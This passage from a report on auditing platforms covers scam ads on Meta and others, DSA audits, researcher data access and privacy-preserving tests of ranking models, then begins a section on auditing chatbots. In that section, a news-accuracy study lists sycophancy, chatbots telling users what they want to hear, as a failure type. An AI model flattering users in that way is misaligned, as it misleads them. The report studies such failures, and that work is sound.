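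| Internal record | Question it answers | What can mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples of impressions | What share of the ads people see are scams? | The landing page may have changed since the ad ran |
| Risk scores | Which advertisers did the company suspect, and when? | A score of 70% may not mean a 70% chance of fraud |
| Advertiser identity and payments | Who paid for the ad? | Stolen identities and forged documents |
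| Links between accounts, such as a shared device or bank card | Has a banned advertiser come back? | An honest firm may share a consultant with a fraudster |
| User reports and their handling | Does the company act when people complain? | Many victims never complain |
| Enforcement history | How many violations lead to a ban? | The rules may have changed |
| Revenue | What does the company earn from scam ads? | Removing an ad costs less than it paid, because another takes its place |
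| Experiments on delivery | Does a measure reduce scams or move them elsewhere? | A test in one country can miss effects in others |

A random sample of impressions gives the best estimate of how often people see scams, but it can miss small campaigns. One interviewee told Gurley and Allen that illegal sellers want "1000 highly targeted views in 10 minutes" and then disappear. A sample of a few thousand impressions would almost never include an ad from such a campaign, even if the victims lost a great deal of money. The auditor therefore also needs to examine ads that users reported and ads from advertisers with high risk scores. These samples will contain more scams, but they can't be used to estimate how common scams are.

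Reviewers also have to look beyond the ad. According to the interviewees, platforms tend to check only the page an ad links to, and a scammer can replace that page after the platform has approved it. A buyer may learn that a product is counterfeit only when it arrives two weeks later, and by then may be unable to find the ad again to report it.

### What Reuters learned from Meta's records

Most of what the public knows about such records comes from the internal Meta documents that Horwitz (2025) described in November 2025. Meta estimated that it was showing "higher risk" scam ads, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, 15 billion times a day. According to a document from late 2024, these ads brought in about $7 billion a year, roughly 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

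Meta's separate projection of 10.1% of 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, also covers illegal gambling and banned goods, so it is not an estimate of scam revenue alone. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the company had later arrived at a lower number, which he declined to give. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, Meta also told journalists that fraud accounts for less than 10% of its revenue. That is consistent with the documents, since the 10.1% included more than fraud.

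Stone also said that the documents gave a selective view of Meta's work. He may be right, because Reuters could report only on the documents it had seen. An inside auditor could ask for the revised estimate, find out which ads Meta had excluded from it, and check a sample of those ads.

According to other documents, Meta executives met with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024 and then planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said that this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

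By comparison, Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. The $135 million limit is about 4% of that. The team could probably have removed more than 4% of these ads, because when an ad drops out of the auction, the next-highest bidder takes the space and Meta loses only the difference in revenue. But the limit also had to cover honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. An inside auditor could use the auction records to calculate how many scam ads stayed up because of the limit.

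Enforcement records also show how strictly a company applies its written rules. Meta prohibits scams, but it blocked small advertisers only after flagging them for financial fraud at least eight times. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active.

In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. The reports were about messages, not ads. But people who get no response may stop reporting, which could explain part of the 58% fall in scam ad reports that Stone cited.

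### Chinese advertisers and identity checks

In December 2025, Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham reported on Meta's advertising business in China, which brought in more than $18 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team reduced the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. The team was then asked to pause its work because of a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", according to a document. Meta disbanded the team and resumed accepting new Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

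The return to 16% is fairly good evidence that the enforcement had worked. Something else could have caused the fall to 9%, such as a change in what scammers were selling, but it would be quite a coincidence for that to reverse just after the team stopped work. The figures can't show how much the team itself contributed, because Meta also dropped other restrictions around the same time.

The documents also help explain how the ads stayed up. Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies, and when its software flags one of their ads, the ad keeps running until a person has reviewed it. The review can take days or never happen. In May 2025, staff found that 800 accounts had run $28 million worth of prohibited ads in a month, and that more than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with this protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, and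 another answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that made up only $2.8 million of the total. Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

Horwitz tested this route himself. He told smaller agencies that he wanted to break Meta's rules, and they sold him access to accounts belonging to Meta's Chinese partners. His ads promised a return of 10% a week and appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 people. When people responded, he told them that he was a reporter and that such returns were too good to be true. Ofcom's researchers could not have discovered this route because they never submitted an ad. But Horwitz's few ads could prove only that the route existed, and measuring how much money passed through it required Meta's own records.

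Meta's experiments with identity checks show why an auditor should look at more than one country. When Taiwan and Singapore required platforms to verify advertisers, Meta found in tests that scam ads there fell immediately by as much as 29%. But the delivery system then showed the blocked ads more often to users elsewhere. An auditor with data only from Taiwan would have reported a success, while Meta's staff could see that some of the harm had moved to other countries.

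### How certain should a platform be before it bans an advertiser?

Suppose Meta's systems give each of 1,000 advertisers a 70% probability of fraud. If these scores are accurate, about 700 are fraudulent, but Meta bans none of them because its threshold is 95%. With a 70% threshold, it would ban all 1,000, including about 300 honest businesses.

Some of these businesses could lose most of their customers. Gurley and Allen's interviewees described small firms that platforms had flagged because someone managing their ads had a history of fraud elsewhere. One bad record makes little difference to a large advertiser with many ad managers, but a small firm may have only one or two.

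The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If F is the harm from leaving a fraudulent advertiser active, H is the harm from banning an honest one, and p is the probability of fraud, a ban reduces the expected harm when

p × F > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (F + H)

A 95% threshold makes sense only if H is 19 times F, meaning that banning one honest advertiser is as bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones active. At a threshold of 70%, the ratio is about 2.3. A ratio of 19 is hard to defend when the fraudulent advertisers are trying to steal people's savings, though it might be reasonable for a less serious violation. If the company considers only its own revenue, F leaves out the victims' losses, and banning a fraudster who pays for ads looks like a cost.

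The calculation assumes that the scores are accurate, which an inside auditor can check. The auditor would randomly pick advertisers with scores near 70%, investigate each one, and see whether about 70% are fraudulent. If only 40% are, lowering the threshold would harm twice as many honest businesses as expected. The auditor should also repeat the calculation with advertisers weighted by spending, because a few can spend far more than the rest. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

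A platform can also act without banning anyone. Meta's penalty bids are one example. Gurley and Allen's interviewees recommended identity checks and a delay before a new account can reach a large audience. Suppose an identity check stopped 80% of fraudulent advertisers and 5% of honest ones. Of the 1,000 advertisers above, it would stop 560 fraudsters and 15 honest businesses. These rates are invented, and real checks may well do worse, since consultants hired by Meta found that fraudsters in China were using AI to forge documents.

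### How companies should audit themselves

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, sets out the best-known framework for internal audits. The framework draws on methods from industries such as aerospace and medical devices, and divides an audit into five stages. The auditors first set the scope by considering what the system is for and whom it could harm. They then map the people involved in building and using it, collect documents such as descriptions of the training data and the model, and test the system. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and plan how to reduce the remaining risks.

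Raji and colleagues wanted auditors to work alongside developers so a company could fix or abandon a harmful product before release. They acknowledged that internal auditors share the interests of the company they examine. Their framework is a useful guide to what a company should record about a new ad-ranking model, but an audit of scam ads must also continue after release, because scammers change their methods in response to enforcement.

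Gurley and Allen's interviewees therefore recommended continuous measurement. They said staff at large platforms should regularly review random samples of ad impressions as well as the most viewed ads, and estimate the share of impressions and revenue that comes from fraud. Staff should also record how long it takes to remove a scam ad, how many people see it before it is removed, and how often reviewers make mistakes. These recommendations come from professional experience, and Gurley and Allen did not test which ones reduce fraud the most.

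Measuring harm achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on the results. The interviewees wanted one person to be accountable for reducing fraud, and a clear process for cases where this conflicts with revenue. Before closing the Chinese accounts worth $2.8 million a month, safety staff at Meta wanted to make sure that colleagues responsible for ad growth would not object. An inside auditor could look for similar cases and find out who had final authority over each decision.

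The interviewees also warned that a company can improve its numbers by changing its definitions. Their example was "ad farms", websites that exist only to show ads. A platform might define an ad farm as a site where ads fill at least 30% of the page, then raise the threshold to 80% and report a large fall in ad farms. To prevent this, they suggested giving auditors and regulators every past version of the company's definitions and moderator instructions, along with a set of ads and the decisions made on them. An auditor checking whether Meta had met its 6% target for 2026 should therefore apply the 2024 definition to a sample of ads from 2026.

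### What hired auditors test under the Digital Services Act

Each platform chooses and pays the firm that carries out its yearly DSA audit. The large accounting and consulting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The law entitles auditors to all relevant data, so they could in principle examine every record in the table above. Meta (2024) says that more than 40 of its staff spent over 20,000 hours supporting the first audit of Facebook and Instagram.

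Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds that much of the audit effort went into checking procedures. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on what the law means, so it used the text of the DSA and Meta's own definitions of unclear terms as its standard. To test whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content, EY inspected a submission and saw that the sender had received a confirmation. EY did not report a large-scale test, such as sending many notices and recording what happened to each.

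This approach can miss problems that an ordinary user would notice. Article 38 of the DSA requires platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save this choice when users made it, but EY did not mention the problem. In its YouTube audit, EY also said it offered no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. The auditors of TikTok and LinkedIn made similar statements. An audit with these exclusions could not establish whether a delivery system sends scam ads to the people most likely to respond.

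The reports are still useful because they reveal some of the thresholds platforms set for themselves. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. According to its audit report, Facebook starts suspending users after seven violations in a year, and then blocks their access in the region for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient.

### What the audits concluded about scam ads

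Hired auditors have reached few conclusions about how well platforms manage the risk of scam ads. In the first round of audits, published in late 2024, EY gave no conclusion for Facebook on 14 provisions, including the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35). EY reasoned that the European Commission, which was investigating Meta, might have evidence EY had not seen. For TikTok, KPMG gave no conclusion on the same duties or on the duty to keep a public ad library.

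KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round of audits, which covered 23 services. Auditors gave 19 of them a negative overall opinion and issued no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram because of the Commission's investigations. For several social media companies, they again reached no conclusion on Articles 34 and 35. KPMG describes the rules on ad transparency and ad libraries as a high-risk area with persistent gaps in the data. This is consistent with the meaningless payer names that researchers found in Meta's library. However, these rules concern what the public can learn about an ad, so a platform could comply fully and still show many scams.

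The 19 negative opinions are less serious than they sound, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Google (2025) objected to this rule because its services had met 94% of the obligations its auditor examined, and a negative conclusion might concern only poor documentation. KPMG also counted conclusions on individual obligations and found that the negative share fell from 11% to 6% in a year, while the positive share rose from 72% to 79%. However, the percentages for positive, qualified and negative conclusions add up to 100 in both years, so they evidently leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, which include many of the most disputed ones.

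*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third-round reports that had come out by 1 December 2026. It found that scams were a recurring topic in the platforms' own risk assessments, but warned that neither these assessments nor the audits show whether companies are keeping users safe.

Two days later, the European Commission reached a preliminary view on the duties that EY had left open in 2024. It found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely and how severe scam ads were, and had done too little to detect fake accounts that post them in large numbers. It also noted that the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest these findings. The Commission relied on public evidence, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators,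 and did not mention the audits.

### Are the audits independent?

Critics of hired auditors use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a company look accountable without seriously testing it. Albert asks whether the DSA already suffers from "audit capture", in which platforms gain control over the process meant to check them. His main example is X. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give negative conclusions on the duty to assess and reduce risks, and it did so even though the Commission was already investigating X. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation and advertising contributed to those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation.

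Auditors are cautious partly because the law does not spell out what counts as an adequate risk assessment, and KPMG argues that they need more guidance. An industry group to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong advises its members to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating. An auditor who approved a company's conduct could face legal claims if the Commission later found a violation. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) of KPMG also see measurable improvements in compliance between the first two rounds of audits. KPMG earns money from these audits, so its view of their results is not neutral.

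Holznagel accepts that the duties are vague, but he finds nothing in the DSA that allows auditors to skip them. EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully, so lack of access was no excuse. He thinks auditors should interpret the law themselves even if they sometimes disagree, because their disagreements would help clarify it. FTI's work on X shows that an auditor can reach conclusions during an investigation. An auditor worried about hidden evidence could limit its conclusion to what it had examined, for example by reporting the share of scams in a random sample of impressions.

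Auditors paid by a platform are sometimes critical of it. FTI also audits Pornhub, and in 2026 it rated the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, rejecting the company's arguments against site-wide age checks. Pornhub had kept FTI after the first of those ratings. X's reasons for changing firms are not public, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. But as long as a platform can choose its next auditor, a firm that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

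## What data do outside auditors need, and how can they get it?

Outside auditors work without a client, but they can get only part of the data they need from public sources. EU law lets researchers request much of the rest, but regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data by mid-September 2026.

### The minimum for an audit of scam ads

The table lists the minimum data an auditor needs and where a researcher in the EU could look for it. "Vetted access" means access to non-public data through a successful request under the DSA.

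| Data | What the auditor cannot conclude without it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Ad content, in every version | Whether the ad is deceptive, since the visible version may be the harmless one | Ad library, which sometimes shows only one version |
| Final landing page, as it was when the ad ran | What the ad was really offering | The auditor's own saved copy |
| Verified payer | Who is responsible, and whether two campaigns have the same buyer | Vetted access; the name in the ad library may be false |
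| Dates on which the ad ran | How long people were at risk | Ad library |
| Impressions by region and age group | Who saw the ad most often | Ad library for reach, vetted access for impressions |
| Targeting and delivery | Whether the advertiser or the platform's software selected the audience | Ad library for the main targeting choices, vetted access for delivery |
| User reports and their times | Whether the platform had a warning | Vetted access |
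| Action taken and its time | Whether the platform responded quickly | Ad library for some removals, vetted access for exact times |
| Total ads and impressions | What share of ads, or of impressions, are scams | Vetted access, or a very large collection from the ad library |

Some questions require several of these items. Suppose a scam ad had 100,000 impressions before the platform removed it, and the first user reported it after 10,000. Then 90% of the exposure came after the platform had a warning. To work this out, the auditor needs the times of the report and the removal, and the number of impressions by hour or day. A single report can be mistaken, so the auditor might repeat the calculation starting from the fifth report.

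The total must also cover the same period, country and service as the scam ads. An auditor who counts scam ad impressions on Instagram in Austria in March must divide them by all ad impressions on Instagram in Austria that month.

### Data that is already public

Anyone can search the ad libraries that the DSA requires, though these libraries have gaps. According to the European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025), researchers can also use the DSA Transparency Database, which tracks platforms' moderation decisions almost in real time and has its own research API. The database can help auditors study how a platform enforces its rules, but auditors of scam ads also need to find out how many people saw each ad before the platform acted.

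Article 40(12) of the DSA covers other data that is publicly accessible on a platform, such as posts and comments. This data could include the pages scammers run and the warnings victims leave under an ad. Researchers have to apply directly to the platform. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator that oversees many of the largest platforms, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that it cannot apply for them.

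Access depends partly on how each platform interprets the law. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarises a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller said that people still disagree about which data counts as public, and that platforms' application procedures differ widely. Researchers can report the outcome of their applications to a tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. Bruns reports that such tracking found X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Approval doesn't guarantee useful data, and the European Commission has preliminarily found TikTok's access inadequate too.

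### Requests for non-public data

Article 40(4) lets "vetted researchers" obtain data that a platform does not publish. The detailed rules, known as a delegated act, came into force on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025).

A researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that oversees the DSA. The coordinator in the researcher's country can help with the application, but the coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated by September 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

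If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. An analysis by the law firm Matheson on Mondaq notes that the platform could then ask for changes, enter mediation, or appeal under Irish broadcasting law. The coordinator can withdraw access if the researcher breaks the terms of access.

Applicants must meet strict conditions. According to Weller, they must work at an academic institution, be free of commercial interests and study a systemic risk in the EU. They must show that they cannot get the data another way, and they need a data management plan, a data protection assessment and security that meets recognised standards. A study of several platforms requires a separate application for each. But applicants can live anywhere, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's guide.

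Researchers also have to work out what data to request. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called those published so far superficial. An auditor of scam ads could start from the internal records that Gurley and Allen's interviewees described. The auditor might request a random sample of 4,500 ad impressions in one country, with the viewer's age group, the landing page, the advertiser's fraud score, and the times of any reports and removal. That sample would be enough to estimate a scam share of about 3% to within half a percentage point.

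Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and their topics included illegal content and advertising transparency. The next day, Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had yet obtained access. Coordinators still had not approved any application when Weller spoke on 16 September, more than ten months after the route opened.

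In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one group of applicants described how its request for TikTok data was refused. The group applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator replied on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, that the application had failed on five of seven points. For example, the applicants had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers and had said too little about their independence from commercial interests. These failings concern the paperwork rather than the value of the research, so later applicants may be able to avoid them.

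Some evidence will be gone before even a successful application is approved, so auditors should keep saving ads and landing pages while they wait.

### How the Commission has enforced access

The Commission enforces these duties in stages. It can request information, open an investigation, announce preliminary findings and finally decide that a platform has broken the law (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It can then fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A platform can avoid a fine by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding.

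On 24 October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. The Commission also criticised Facebook's and Instagram's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

In December 2025 the Commission fined X in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. About €40 million of the fine was for failing to give researchers proper access to public data, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. After hearing from more than 20 researchers and experts, the Commission found that X interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly and did not review applications properly. X also set its data quotas too low and prohibited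 researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping. The Commission did not find a breach in how long X gave researchers access.

AliExpress, the Chinese-owned shopping site, avoided a decision of this kind by making commitments, and Meta has settled part of its case in the same way. *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes Meta's promises to simplify reporting and complaints, which the European Commission made binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months from that date to carry them out. The promises do not cover researchers' access to data.

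All of these cases concern public data. Coordinators had not approved any requests under the vetted route by September, so the Commission has not had a platform refusal that would test that route.

### Access in the UK, the US and Brazil

Outside the EU, researchers rely more on access that companies choose to offer and can withdraw. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) notes that X withdrew its free research API in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying public posts, a year later. Boutopoulou works for a taskforce that promotes better access for British researchers. British auditors have one advantage in studying scam ads, because Meta's ad library includes ordinary commercial ads shown in the UK. Gen used these ads for its count.

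In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have required platforms with at least 25 million monthly users to give data to researchers approved by the National Science Foundation. It was still a bill in 2023, according to the final version of *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022). American authorities have sometimes secured outside checks through litigation instead. In a 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice over discriminatory ad delivery, Facebook agreed to let an outside reviewer verify changes to its algorithms. A settlement like this helps only with the system and the harm it covers.

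Researchers in all of these countries can apply under the DSA, but only to study risks in the EU. A British researcher could request data about scam ads shown in Ireland, for example, but not about those shown in Britain.

NetLab UFRJ, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, developed a way to compare access to platform data in the EU, the UK and Brazil. Between October and December 2025, pairs of its researchers assessed 15 platforms, testing their data-access tools where they could. They scored access to users' posts and access to ads separately, from 0 to 100. For ads, a platform can earn 37.5 points for an API, 22.5 for a website from which people can extract ads, and 15 for including ads that have stopped running. The other 25 points depend on 33 smaller criteria.

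Ten of the 15 platforms had an ad library. Nine of these were designated under the DSA, and the tenth, Threads, shares Meta's library. The other platforms that the EU had not designated at the time, including Telegram, Reddit and Kwai (a Chinese video app), had no library. This suggests that the DSA has led some platforms to create ad libraries, although Meta's is older than the law. The EU has since designated Reddit, so whether Reddit adds a library will be a test of the law's effect.

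NetLab's total score can mislead an auditor of scam ads. An ad library that covers only certain categories, such as political ads, earns half the points on each of the three main criteria. It could still score up to 62.5, which NetLab classes as "limited", its second-best level, but an auditor would find almost no investment or shopping scams there. NetLab also publishes the answers to individual criteria, which are more useful for choosing where to audit.

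### Testing a ranking model without seeing anyone's data

Auditors need access to the ranking model to answer some questions. If older people see more scam ads, an outside auditor can't easily tell whether the model ranks those ads higher for them or other advertisers are bidding less to reach them. Running a scam ad as a test could also create victims.

Imana and colleagues propose that platforms let approved auditors query the model directly. They developed the idea for job ads. For scam ads it could work as follows:

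1. The auditor recruits older and younger volunteers, then uploads a list of each group's accounts along with a copy of a known scam ad.
2. The platform uses its ranking model to calculate a relevance score for each volunteer, which estimates how likely that person is to engage with the ad. It keeps factors such as the time of day the same for everyone. It doesn't have to show anybody the ad.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group received each score, adds random noise to the counts and returns them to the auditor.
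4. The auditor tests whether the scores of the two groups differ by more than an agreed amount.

The noise is there because a relevance score can reveal something private. If a platform rates an ad for disability insurance as highly relevant to someone, that person may be disabled or care for someone who is. Imana and colleagues therefore require differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the results can depend on any one person. A procedure M has this property if

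Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S and every two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ only in whether they include one particular person. The smaller ε is, the stronger the protection. With ε = 0.1, including a person can make any result at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.

One person can change a count by at most one, so a little noise is enough to hide any one person's effect. The platform draws this noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. On average, the noise changes each count by one person if ε is 1 and by ten people if ε is 0.1. Each additional question about the same volunteers weakens the protection, so ten questions with ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 1.

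Because of the noise, the auditor may need more volunteers. Let α be the largest gap between groups that the auditor will accept, δ the permitted chance of error, A the number of groups and Y the number of possible scores. The number of people needed in each group is

without privacy: n ≥ (2 / α²) × ln(2AY / δ)

with privacy: n ≥ (8 / α²) × ln(3AY / δ)

The paper's example has two groups, 100 possible scores, an accepted gap of 20 percentage points and a 5% chance of error. The auditor needs 450 people per group without privacy protection and 1,879 with it, about four times as many. With an accepted gap of 5 points, the auditor would need about 7,200 people per group without privacy protection and 30,100 with it. By comparison, Ali and colleagues' whole panel had 132 people.

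Privacy may require much less extra data than the factor of four suggests, because that factor comes mainly from a cautious step in the proof, which reserves half of the permitted error for the noise. With ε = 1, the noise changes each count by only about one person, which hardly matters in a group of 450.

The choice of test matters more. The test in the paper's example compares the share of each group at each score separately. Suppose the older volunteers' scores were spread evenly from 81 to 90 and the younger volunteers' from 11 to 20. The groups would differ by at most 10 percentage points at any single score, so the model would pass as fair, even though it rated the scam ad as far more relevant to every older volunteer than to any younger one. Imana and colleagues also describe a version for continuous scores, which compares the share of each group above a given score. The gap in the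 share scoring above 50 would be 100 percentage points. An auditor of scam ads should use this version, but would have to recalculate the sample size because the noise from several counts adds up.

### Harms that the method does not reach

A difference in relevance scores does not show how many scam ads people see. That also depends on how many scams pass the platform's review, whom the advertisers target and how much they bid. The method would not detect a model that gave scam ads high scores for everyone, because it measures differences between groups. It also could not identify the few people who see the most scams, since differential privacy is designed to hide individuals. The method does not cover what happens after a click, such as a conversation in a private chat.

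The auditor also has to trust the platform to run the same model that it uses for real ads and to report the scores honestly. Imana and colleagues think this is reasonable if the law punishes cheating, and they cite the penalties Volkswagen paid for breaking emissions rules. But Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise official tests and pollute less during them, and it did this for years before it was caught. Platforms also make honest mistakes, as when Facebook accidentally gave researchers faulty data and undermined the studies based on it. An auditor should therefore compare the platform's answers with independent evidence, such as the ads that a panel of users receives.

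The proposal also remained theoretical in the 2023 paper, which left building a prototype with a platform to future work.

### Privacy, trade secrets and help for scammers

Platforms have often cited users' privacy as a reason to withhold data. Facebook argued that EU data protection law limited what it could share with researchers. When the Commission was preparing its rules on vetted access, platforms also warned that researchers might handle sensitive data carelessly. Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell such data. The complaint is fair, but researchers could still be careless, so some safeguards are necessary.

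Most of the minimum data for a scam audit describes ads and advertisers. The auditor needs to know how many impressions went to people over 65, but not who those people were. User reports are more sensitive because victims may include their names or bank details. The platform could supply each report's time and category without its text. Differential privacy would not help protect the name of whoever paid for the ad, because the auditor needs the exact name. But someone who pays to address the public has a weaker claim to anonymity than someone who sees the ad.

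Companies also want to protect trade secrets. With the method of Imana and colleagues, the platform would give access only to approved auditors, who would see noisy scores but no code or training data. Amazon objected even to publishing information about its advertisers and won a court order delaying that duty, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned the order on appeal, as Peers recounts. Pornhub and another pornography site asked for similar delays but did not get them.

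Disclosure could also help scammers avoid the signals that raise an advertiser's fraud score. Meta's 95% threshold is less useful to them because they can't see their scores. Vetted access would reduce the risk by letting auditors publish error rates and removal times while keeping the signals confidential. Secrecy gives limited protection, though, because scammers can upload hundreds of versions of an ad and see which ones stay up.

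### Legal risks for researchers

Researchers who collect data without a platform's consent may lose their accounts or face legal threats. According to Imana and colleagues, Facebook threatened legal action against researchers who scraped its site, changed its APIs in ways that broke auditing tools, and shut down accounts used by New York University's Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising with data from volunteers. NetLab left scraping out of its assessment because of the risk, but it recommends that lawmakers regulate lawful and ethical scraping.

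After the decision against X, a platform that breaks Article 40(12) by prohibiting eligible researchers in the EU from scraping public data will find it harder to justify punishing them for scraping. This protection covers only public data on designated platforms and research on risks in the EU, so a researcher in Britain or the United States who studies local users can't rely on it. It also doesn't clearly cover test accounts, which may break a platform's rules against false identities, and researchers must still comply with data protection law.

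Before collecting data, an auditor should record why the research qualifies under Article 40(12), which public pages it will cover and how it will protect any personal data. Applying for the platform's official access first is also sensible, because a refusal, or months without an answer, would help to show why scraping was necessary.

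## How are chatbots, image generators and automated decisions audited for harm?

Auditors can often use an ad library to look up a scam ad that many people saw, but chatbots have no equivalent. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, usually in private, and may answer the same question differently the next time. If it gives dangerous advice in 1% of its replies to a particular question, an auditor who asks once will almost certainly get a harmless reply. The auditor would have to ask about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply.

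A chatbot's answer also depends on the earlier messages in a conversation. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, notes that signs of risk can be subtle and appear across several messages, and says it has been working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. An auditor who sends only single questions would miss failures that arise over several messages.

The table compares the four main sources of evidence.

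| Source | What an auditor can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | How often a system fails on a fixed set of questions | People may ask different questions |
| Public outputs | How common a harm is among outputs that anyone can see | Private use may be worse |
| Donated conversations | What volunteers ask and how the system replies | Volunteers may leave out the chats that matter most |
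| Company logs | How common a harm is among all users | Outsiders can't check the count |

### Testing chatbots with news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests with scripted prompts. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. One question, according to the German broadcaster DW, was "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" Journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers.

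The error rate depends on what counts as an error. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20% of answers. Some 45% had a significant issue of any kind, including the 31% with serious sourcing problems, such as crediting a claim to the wrong outlet. ASIS International reports that the share rises to 81% when minor issues are included. The headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* uses the 45% figure, so a reader could easily conclude that nearly half of the answers contained false statements.

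Scripted questions are good for comparing systems. When four assistants were asked the same kinds of questions, Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, while the other three each had one in less than 25%. A difference this large must therefore come mostly from the assistants. Repeating a test can also show change over time. For questions about BBC content, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%.

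These percentages don't show how often users get a bad answer, because the broadcasters chose the questions. Suppose a chatbot gets 40% of questions about breaking news wrong and 10% of questions about older events. A test with equal numbers of each would find an error rate of 25%. But if only a tenth of users' questions are about breaking news, users get wrong answers 13% of the time. An auditor can't make this correction without knowing what people ask.

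The wording of a question can also affect the answer. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study lists excessive sensitivity to wording as a type of failure. This includes sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which a journalist's neutral question is less likely to trigger than a question from someone who already believes a rumour. The test also covered fewer separate questions than its 3,000 answers suggest, about 34 per broadcaster when the answers are divided among 22 broadcasters and four assistants. The reviewers worked for news organisations, which have a stake in how AI companies use their journalism.

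Newer tests have similar limits. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on politics, health, foreign affairs and other news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 36% can't be compared with the 20% in the EBU study to judge whether chatbots have become less accurate, because the two tests used different questions, chatbots and standards.

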